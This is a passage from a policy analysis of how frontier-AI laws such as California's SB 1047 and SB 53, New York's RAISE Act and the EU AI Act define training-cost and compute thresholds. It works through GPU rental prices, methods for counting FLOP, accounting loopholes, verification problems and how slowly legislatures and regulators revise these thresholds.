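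Neither text specifies a contract length, although longer contracts often have lower prices. In October 2026 a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server on a five-year contract, compared with 87,000 for a one-year lease elsewhere in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Large customers can get much bigger discounts. For *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked cloud companies for quotes and found that some were substantially below the public list prices. They used the price of a three-year commitment as the closest match to what developers pay, even for developers that rent for less time.

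SB 1047 also left open which chip's price to use. It priced "a quantity of computing power", which could mean the chip-hours a developer used or the number of operations it performed. A developer with old A100s might argue for the second meaning and price its operations as if it had rented newer chips. By Clark's estimates, that would cut the cost of 10^26 FLOP from $119 million to $69 million.

Fixing the price at the start of training settles which date's prices apply, but rents can change quickly. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that H100 rents rose 63% in one month. With an increase that large, starting an 8-bit run a month later would raise its cost from $69 million to $113 million. SB 1047 also based fines on prices "at the time of training" rather than at the start, so for a run lasting several months, the fine could be based on a different cost from the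 one that brought the model under the bill.

The developer would have made the first assessment itself, and nobody would have had to check it if it put the cost below $100 million. AGORA's copy of the bill requires annual outside audits and signed compliance statements only from developers of covered models, so a company that put its cost at $98 million would have needed neither. The Attorney General could still have sued, but would probably have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable, which is hard when several averages are defensible. Cloud companies would have provided some outside evidence, because the bill required them to record the identity and payment details of customers using enough compute to train a covered model, but no such records would exist for a developer that trained on its own chips.

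### One run at ten prices

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million if an H100-hour costs about $1.44 with 16-bit numbers, or $2.88 with 8-bit numbers. The table gives ten cost estimates for this run, using the H100 prices above and in the earlier discussion of rents.

| How the H100-hour is priced | Price | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, hardware cost spread over six years | $0.68 | $48 million | $24 million |
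| Cloud company's internal rate (hypothetical) | $0.80 | $55 million | $28 million |
| Owned, hardware cost spread over three years | $1.37 | $95 million | $48 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million | $59 million |
| Bulk rental, 2024 | $2.00 | $139 million | $69 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million | $82 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million | $95 million |
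| Spot rental, March 2026 | $2.82 | $196 million | $98 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $245 million | $123 million |
| Nebius on-demand price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $313 million | $156 million |

The internal rate is an assumed price that a cloud company charges its own AI laboratory. It covers hardware costs spread over six years and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with no profit. Real internal rates are private.

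The 16-bit run costs more than $100 million at every rental price, but less than that if the developer owns the chips. SB 1047 specified cloud prices, so the gaps in its wording would not have changed whether this run crossed the $100 million threshold. Those gaps would have mattered for the 8-bit run, which costs between $59 million and $156 million depending on the rental price.

A law based on owners' accounts would have to specify how long a chip lasts. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a single quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server. Divided among eight chips, that is about 16 yuan per chip-hour if the server lasts three years and about 8 if it lasts six. The five-year rental quote is 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, so an owner could report a cost above or below the rent by choosing the period.

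Investors are already arguing about how many years a chip's cost should be spread over. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) recounts that the fund manager Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of understating their costs by lengthening the assumed lifetimes of their chips. Rental prices have since lent the companies some support. Asianet Newsable reports an Andreessen Horowitz calculation that rents in 2026 were 9% to 143% higher than if chips had lost value evenly over six years. But chips were in short supply then, and the higher rents don't establish how long the chips will stay useful.

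### What a market-price rule already fixes

A developer can record a low training cost without having used less compute. The next table lists common reasons for this and whether a rule like SB 1047's addresses them.

| Arrangement | Effect on the developer's accounts | Does market pricing correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the company designs itself | Hardware appears at close to production cost | Yes, if outsiders can rent the chip |
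| Cloud credits in exchange for shares | The developer pays little or no cash | Yes |
| Discounts from an affiliate | Compute appears at a low internal price | Yes |
| Subsidised electricity | Running costs are lower | Yes |
| An old fixed-price contract | Compute appears at a past price | Yes |
| Leaving out failed and preparatory runs | The developer counts fewer chip-hours | No |

It is hard to estimate the cost of hardware that a company makes for itself, such as Google's TPU chips. Cottier and colleagues had no purchase prices for TPUs, so they estimated that one TPU v4 would have cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Cloud prices avoid this guesswork for the TPUs that customers can rent, but where Google is the main seller, its own price list largely determines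 the "market" average. A chip that Google used only internally would have no rental price.

Cloud credits raise a different problem when a start-up receives them in return for shares. If a cloud company provides $150 million of computing time this way, the start-up pays no cash, and its cost depends on the value of a private company's shares. A rule based on the market price of computing time avoids the need to value the shares. New York's definition was slightly less clear because it began with the "cost incurred to pay for compute". A start-up might have argued that it incurred no cost, but the instruction to use market prices probably defeats that argument.

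Affiliates can charge each other almost any price. Shanghai Metals Market found a Chinese university charging its own users about 38% less than the market rate for a consumer-grade chip, and attributed such gaps to subsidies and different costs. The same discount would cut the cost of the training run in the worked example from $139 million to about $87 million, but it would not have changed whether SB 1047 covered the model. The bill also let courts make affiliates share liability if they had arranged their structure to avoid it, but this did not affect how the threshold was calculated.

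Cheap electricity matters much less. The run in the worked example uses about $8 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even free power would bring an owner under the threshold only if the run's cost was already close to it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy made up 2–6% of the full cost, including staff, of developing four well-known models.

Valuing compute at market prices doesn't correct for chip-hours that the developer leaves out. New York's definition counted only "the final training run". SB 1047 didn't use that phrase, but a developer could argue that its reference to the compute used to train the model excludes abandoned attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is usually 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence includes the open model BLOOM, whose developers used about 63% of their compute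 on smaller versions. At the median ratio, a developer whose final run cost $60 million would have used about $132 million of compute in total.

Developers also partly control what counts as training cost and what counts as experimentation. If engineers find a fault halfway through a run, they may resume from an earlier saved version. The discarded work cost money and may have taught them how to finish the run, but they can call it an experiment and leave it out of the training cost. Counting every experiment would create another problem, because one experiment can inform several models and someone would have to divide its cost among them.

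### Four figures for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 show how much the accounting method affects the result, even when researchers have no reason to understate the cost. The cloud figure below is an approximation based on their finding that costs calculated from cloud prices are, on average, about twice as high as costs calculated from energy and the value the hardware loses during training.

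| Method | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices | About $80 million |
| Hardware value used up in all development, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying all the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

Including research staff raises the total again. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the full development cost of the models studied, which would put GPT-4 at roughly $140 million to $190 million. Each way of counting is reasonable, but a law that set a threshold of "$100 million in training cost" without specifying the method could either cover GPT-4 or exempt it.

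For the first row, Cottier and colleagues estimated how much value the chips lose while the developer trains on them. They assumed that a chip's value falls by about 28% a year, in line with the progress of newer hardware:

Hardware cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

In the worked example, where a new H100 costs $36,000 including its share of the server and network, this method gives $92 million. Electricity brings the total to about $100 million. If the chips were a year old, the total would be about $74 million. A developer could therefore get below a threshold based on this method by training the same model on year-old chips.

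Cottier and colleagues recommend this approach over cloud prices for frontier models because it is closer to what large developers spend. A legislator may still prefer cloud prices because they treat owners and renters alike. The choice affects where the threshold should be set, since $100 million at cloud prices corresponds on average to about $50 million in hardware and energy costs for an owner.

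Neither method is precise enough to classify a training run whose cost is close to a legal threshold. Cottier and colleagues tested both on Meta's OPT-175B, whose training log recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Their cloud estimate was about 25% too low and the other about 65% too low. The methods give much closer results for the growth in costs, at 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. A growth rate helps a legislature choose a threshold, but enforcing that threshold requires a cost figure for an individual model.

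### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known published training cost is for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The figure attracted wide attention because V3 seemed to perform nearly as well as the best models at a small fraction of their cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

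| Stage of V3's training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later refinement | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also left out staff costs. It was based on an assumed rental price for chips, so it didn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips and didn't come from its accounts.

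Such figures lose their qualifications when people compare them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3's $5.576 million in a table of model costs. The same column lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, but that covers only its reinforcement learning stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open American model, also gives a cost at $2 an hour, $2.75 million, but reports elapsed time as a more representative measure. According to the paper, later training and repeated tests of the model use significant computing time that pre-training hours don't include.

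Outsiders have checked DeepSeek's count of chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that V3 needed about 2.5 million, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's, mostly because it uses a price of about $1.16 an hour. The similar hour counts are good evidence that the final run was as small as DeepSeek reported. They don't show how many experiments came before, because that can't be inferred from the model's size.

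If DeepSeek's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues' ratios suggest, it would have cost roughly $6.7 million to $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Buying the 2,048 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $74 million at the H100 price used above. DeepSeek's whole research programme may have cost far more, but that figure would be relevant to a threshold for developers rather than for individual models.

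V3 would have been exempt from SB 1047 under any of these methods. The final run would have cost $100 million only if H800s rented for about $36 an hour. The model's training compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was also far below the bill's threshold. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million would have been close to correct under New York's original definition, which used the cost of the final run at market prices. Critics who objected that this was not the true cost of building V3 had a good point about the economics of AI, but their objection would not have changed the legal result.

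The assumed price matters for the $5 million thresholds in some bills. V3's final run costs less than $5 million if an H800 rents for under $1.79 an hour. Under Michigan's bill, the run would meet the $5 million condition at DeepSeek's price but fail it at the price in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. To be covered, the company would also need to spend $100 million on training within a year. The result of New York's original $5 million test for distilled models would also have depended on the assumed price. If a law required US prices, the developer would have to choose an American substitute for the H800, which was made for China.

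### Repairing the definition

A legislature could name a published price index instead of leaving the developer to work out the average price of compute. In August 2026, Dina (2026) observed in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that companies buying identical capacity could pay very different rates without knowing it. Naming an index has become easier since then. The exchange operator CME Group was planning futures contracts on H100 and B200 rents at the time, based on Silicon Data's indexes. Futures prices would also give a developer some idea, before it starts training, of what its compute will cost for legal purposes.

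S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for commodities, has since announced daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips. The prices cover on-demand rentals and cheaper ones that the provider can interrupt, but not the long private contracts that large developers use. They also exclude TPUs and older chips such as the A100. A statute would still have to choose between the two kinds of rental and provide a rule for chips without a published price. It should also use an average over several months, so that a brief shortage or a large customer's trades couldn't determine which models the law covers.

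A government agency could publish a table each January with one price per chip-hour for each common chip. All training runs that started that year would use it, so developers would know the price in advance and nobody would have to argue about contracts or dates. The agency would need good price data. An early draft of SB 1047 could have supplied some, because it required operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text does not include that requirement.

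Audited accounts would help verify chip-hours but would help less with price, because what a developer paid reflects affiliate discounts and old contracts, which market pricing removes. It would be more useful for auditors to compare the declared hours with invoices and the logs that record which job each chip was running. The developer could list failed runs and experiments separately, so that a regulator could see what it had left out. To close the gap in SB 1047, this reporting duty would have to start below the threshold, for example at half of it. That would burden some companies the law otherwise exempts, though a list of chip-hours is much cheaper to produce than a full safety audit.

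### Does an official price turn dollars back into FLOP?

One objection to an official price is that it makes the dollar threshold pointless. This is true if the price never changes. At a permanent price of $1.39 for every 10^18 operations, $100 million always corresponds to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the legislature could have written that number into the law instead.

With an official price per chip-hour, the compute threshold implied by a cost threshold still depends on utilisation and number format. The next table shows this for a price of $2 per H100-hour.

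| Training run on H100s | Implied compute threshold |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 30% utilisation | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

An inefficient developer still reaches the threshold with less compute than an efficient one. A better chip also lets developers use more compute before reaching the threshold, unless the agency sets the chip's price in proportion to its speed. The threshold is still based on cost, but it changes when the agency publishes a new table rather than whenever the market changes.

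An official price table would let an agency decide who is covered without changing the $100 million threshold. SB 1047 withheld that power from officials, who could change only the compute figures. At $1.50 per H100-hour, the 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million and exceeds the threshold, while at $1.40 it costs $97 million and falls below it. A legislature could limit this discretion by fixing the formula and the data in the statute, but the agency would then have little room to correct the formula if rental contracts changed or developers moved to chips that nobody rents.

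## How operations are counted and how the count can be understated

Counting operations doesn't require price data, but a developer still has to decide which operations to count toward a model and how to calculate the total. Two honest developers can reach different totals for the same training run, and some ways of building a model leave much of the computation out of the count.

### Two counts for one model

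A developer can count operations from the model's architecture. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

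Erben and colleagues checked this shortcut against a detailed calculation that includes attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another and needs more computation for longer texts. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the shortcut was only about 6% too low.

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies chips, time, maximum speed and utilisation. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Assuming an 80-day run at 40% utilisation, the count is:

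16,384 × 6.9 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware count is 18% above the architecture count. The two would agree at 34% utilisation, so a small error in the utilisation estimate could explain the whole gap. Erben and colleagues found that the two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail.

The hardware count can include work the shortcut leaves out, such as minor operations, steps repeated after a failure, and results the chips compute twice to save memory. Whether it does depends on how the developer measures utilisation. The usual measure compares how fast a run processed tokens with the highest speed the chips could reach for that architecture. A hardware count based on this measure largely repeats the architecture count, so close agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is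 right.

The architecture count can be much too high for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, if it includes all of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, well above it. The smaller figure is correct because the model does no computation with the parameters it doesn't use for a token.

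The shortcut also misses most of the computation when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning steps would have left out more than 99% of the total. In reinforcement learning, language models likewise have to generate attempts before they can learn from them.

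### What the EU includes in the total

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets this to mean that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
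| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other work that directly updates the parameters | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
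| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Results computed a second time to save memory |

The rule on discarded samples can determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP on private data written by a model of the same size, and keeps one sample in ten. Generating the data takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, although the training alone is below it.

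Developers can mostly leave discarded training runs out of the total. The guidelines do not mention abandoned runs, but a failed run fits the exemption for experiments if engineers only learned from it what to avoid. If the developer resumes training from a version saved partway through a discarded run, the operations up to that point contributed to the final model and must be counted.

Erben and colleagues had advised the Commission to count less compute. They would have excluded compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly because nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model generated it. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest, for a total of 10^25, though they acknowledged that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule counts all ten, for a total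 of 10^26. This may overstate the combined model's abilities, since merging gives diminishing returns, but it leaves much less room for avoidance.

### Error and notice

A developer may use either counting method, or another one, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of more than 30% between the two methods, so the choice of method can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered.

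If the architecture count is 9 × 10^24 and the hardware count is 1.26 × 10^25, a developer that sincerely trusts the lower figure can stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would have required developers to calculate both counts and use their geometric mean, which here is about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. That would have removed the choice but given every developer more paperwork.

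The Commission expects developers to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute use while the model is in development or on the market, because later training may take the total over the threshold.

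These rules appear to have stayed the same in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for the guidelines, but the European Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

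### When another company changes the model

If the original developer keeps training its model, even after release, the extra compute counts toward the same total. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company cannot find or estimate that original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

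The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more operations on a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as many operations for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 10 billion.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the second company has added only 31% of the original compute, so it would normally have no duties as the model's developer. An earlier AI Office proposal, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, would have added the two amounts together. The final guidelines dropped that test, although the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

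### California's shorter definition

California's SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. This prevents a developer from avoiding the 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping pre-training just below it and labelling the remaining training as something else, such as fine-tuning. The law does not prescribe a counting method or mention synthetic data, merged models or an error margin.

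In the example of private synthetic data, the EU total was more than four times the compute used for training. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that writing the data was not part of training. That argument is harder to make for reinforcement learning, which is named in the law. A model's attempts at a problem are part of reinforcement learning, so a natural reading would include the compute used to produce them.

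SB 53 also treats work on another company's model differently. Its duties, read literally, apply to a developer that itself uses more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but the company used less than half the California threshold. In the EU, the same company would be responsible for a systemic-risk model, because the original was already in that class and the addition exceeds a third of the original's training compute. New York and Illinois closely follow California's definitions and probably have the same gap.

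### Four-bit and sixteen-bit operations

The Commission's guidelines, like the state laws, count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The next table extends the earlier cost comparison of 16-bit and 8-bit numbers to 4-bit numbers, assuming a chip built for all three formats.

| Number format | Operations under the laws | Approximate cost compared with 16-bit | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
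| 16-bit | 10^26 | 100% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 10^26 | 50% | 8 × 10^26 |
| 4-bit | 10^26 | 25% | 4 × 10^26 |

US export rules for AI chips use a weighting like the one in the last column, multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The weighting suits a hardware rule because a manufacturer can't change a chip's score by advertising a different format.

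Weighting operations by bit length would suit a frontier AI law less well than counting them equally. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If that also holds for shorter formats, a 4-bit run is nearly as worrying as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, and an equal count is the better guide to risk. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small developers might prefer the weighted count, which would let them perform four times as many 4-bit operations before reaching the threshold.

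Number formats can also cause errors. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit speed in the hardware formula, and keeps the same utilisation figure, the count is half the true total. When several formats run on the same chips and the developer can't separate them in the logs, Erben and colleagues advise using the speed for the shortest format. This may overstate the total, but a regulator would probably prefer that to an understatement.

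Erben and colleagues' treatment of extremely short number formats is less convincing. Some experimental designs use 1-bit parameters and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the usual formula could then fall to 0.16, but they calculate this from the energy the operations use, not from the number of operations. Using 0.16 would reduce the count for a model with Llama 3.1 405B's size and data from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. A regulator that accepted this figure would be weighting operations by energy under a law that is supposed to count them equally.

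The statutes also differ over which operations they cover. SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer that trained partly with integer operations might argue that those operations don't count in the EU, although they contribute to the model in the same way.

### How much a cumulative rule closes

The next table compares the EU guidelines with SB 53 on arrangements that can make a count come out low.

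| Arrangement | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a run among sites or cloud companies | Everything counts | Everything counts |
| Moving work into later training stages | Everything counts | Everything counts |
| Starting from another company's model | Original compute matters if the addition exceeds a third of it | Developer's own compute probably has to exceed the threshold |
| Distilling a larger model | Teacher's training is left out, but generating private data with it counts | Not mentioned |
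| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training on public synthetic data | Generation is left out | Not mentioned |

A cumulative rule legally settles the first two cases, but regulators still have to find the missing work. In the EU, a developer can't lower its count by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. A chain of unrelated companies is harder to deal with, since each could add less than a third.

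The count mostly leaves out distillation. In the earlier example, a small company uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a student model on a trillion tokens bought from a frontier developer. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating the data takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, is still about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The small company could not calculate that total without knowing the teacher's size, which frontier developers rarely publish.

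The Commission left public synthetic data out of the count because it is hard to distinguish from other text on the internet, and a developer can't know how much compute went into it. But the exemption lets a developer remove its own synthetic data from the count by publishing it. Few companies would want to give rivals a valuable dataset, so this is probably a small loophole for leading developers. It could matter more for developers that already release their models and data.

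### What outsiders can check

Anyone can apply the architecture formula to an open model whose developer publishes its size and amount of training data. For other models, outsiders have to combine rumours, chip counts and typical values. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and another 126 that might be above it. For 10^25 FLOP, the figures were 33 and 22. At both thresholds, there were about two uncertain models for every three identified as above it.

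Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. They say large runs typically last two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation. The shortest run at the lowest utilisation would give 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the longest at the highest would give 4.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips therefore could not tell whether GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold. Knowing the model's size or the length of the run would narrow the range considerably.

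Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also infer compute from test scores and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared total. This would produce many false alarms. Mertens and colleagues found that one company's models could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, and Anthropic has said that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute. A high score is a reason to question a developer, but it can't establish how much compute the developer used.

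Cloud records are better evidence. Multiplying the maximum speed of the rented chips by the rental period gives an upper limit on training compute, and multiplying that limit by a typical utilisation rate gives a likely figure. But customers also use rented chips for experiments and for serving users, and the provider may not know how they divided the time between these uses and training. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer the records. If the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, the records are not independent.

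Regulators can also compare a developer's two counts, but Erben and colleagues would treat a difference as evidence of a breach only if one count were more than about ten times the other. This test might miss a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used 5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures for both counts.

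Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for documents on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, and asked extra questions of those with systemic-risk models. The Office also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on a training run that leaves no evidence outside the company.

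### Operations and dollars on four tests

| Test | Operations | Dollars at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Mostly, from the planned model and data | Partly, because rents can change before training starts |
| One agreed definition | Detailed in the EU, brief in the US states | None |
| Open to outside check | Good for open models, poor for others | Fair for rented chips, poor for owned ones |
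| Costly to understate | Usually, because less compute means a weaker model | Less so, because cheaper chips lower the figure |

Both figures are uncertain before training because developers can't fully predict how much later refinement a model will need. Dollars add uncertainty about price.

Operations are also more clearly defined than cost, although the EU and California would still reach different totals for some models. The two counting methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Cost estimates for the worked example's 16-bit run varied by a factor of 2.7, from $118 million to $313 million, depending on the rental price used for the same chip. Published conversions from operations to dollars also differ. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million, half the worked example's figure.

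Operations have a smaller advantage over cost when a regulator has to check the figure from outside. To verify either figure for a closed model, the regulator needs to know how many chip-hours the developer used. It then needs the chips' utilisation and the number format to calculate operations, or a market price per chip-hour to calculate cost. If the developer rented its chips, invoices may make the cost easier to confirm.

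Operations do best on the fourth test, because a developer that honestly stays below the line usually gives up some capability. Distillation and building on another company's model weaken this advantage, but they usually lower the dollar cost of training too. A developer that makes a false declaration, however, loses nothing unless somebody finds out. In the EU, it can then be fined up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is the same whichever unit the law uses, so its deterrent effect depends on how likely regulators are to obtain chip logs, cloud records or a report from an employee.

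## Whether thresholds are reviewed in time

Heim and Koessler's case for a fixed number of operations depends on somebody reviewing the number as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. Three years later both figures are still in use, and no regulator has used a power to change either. But the AI laws are young. American thresholds for computer exports, mergers and private investments have much longer histories, so they are a better guide to what officials do with a number once it is in force.

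### Who can change the number

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Timetable | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | Still 10^25 FLOP |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | Whenever it amends the decree | Still 10^26 FLOP |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Recommendations by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Still 10^26 FLOP |
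| New York, RAISE Act | The legislature; a new state office can write rules under the Act | When the office or legislature chooses | Not yet in effect |
| 2023 US executive order | The Secretary of Commerce | "As needed on a regular basis" | Revoked with the number unchanged |
| 2026 US executive order | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | First decision due within 60 days | No public definition |

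In the EU, the Commission consults experts from the member states, drafts a delegated act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, so it could supplement the count of operations without new legislation.

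The Commission has had a reason to use this power, since its outside advisers, Erben and colleagues, recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. In the United States, Anthropic wants Congress to adopt 10^25 instead of 10^26. When informed people disagree about whether a threshold should go up or down, the easiest course for an official is to leave it unchanged.

California's officials have less power than the Commission to change thresholds. When he signed SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, based on new technology, international standards and advice from interested groups. Only the legislature can act on these recommendations, and it had already dropped the Attorney General's power to change the definition of a large developer. These limits seem at odds with Governor Newsom's message vetoing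 SB 1047 a year earlier, in which he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a committee analysis, California Legislature, 2025).

New York's amended Act creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could settle questions the statute leaves open, such as how to count operations, much faster than a legislature could. But an agency normally can't use a general rulemaking power to replace a number in the statute.

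Under the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but never finished it. On 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed the order, President Trump rescinded it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which removed both the threshold and the power to review it.

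### How much changes while a revision waits

A decision to change a threshold takes effect after a delay, and frontier AI advances in the meantime. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and Tadepalli's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold.

| Delay | Growth in the largest training runs | Growth in effective compute at a fixed threshold |
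|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Three months (EU objection period) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months (EU period with extension) | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| One year (ordinary California bill) | 5 times | 2.5 times |

California's one-year delay comes from its legislative calendar. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. So if the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators accept it that year, the old one would still apply for 12 months.

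Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants California to act within months, describes two faster routes. An urgency bill takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but because the bill needs so many votes, its more hesitant supporters could weaken it. The governor could instead call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

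None of these waits alone would ruin a threshold. Legislators have chosen thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and a legislature can allow for a few months of growth when it sets a new one. Most of the delay comes before anyone has proposed a change. In the EU, the objection period has never started because the Commission hasn't yet drafted a delegated act on the threshold.

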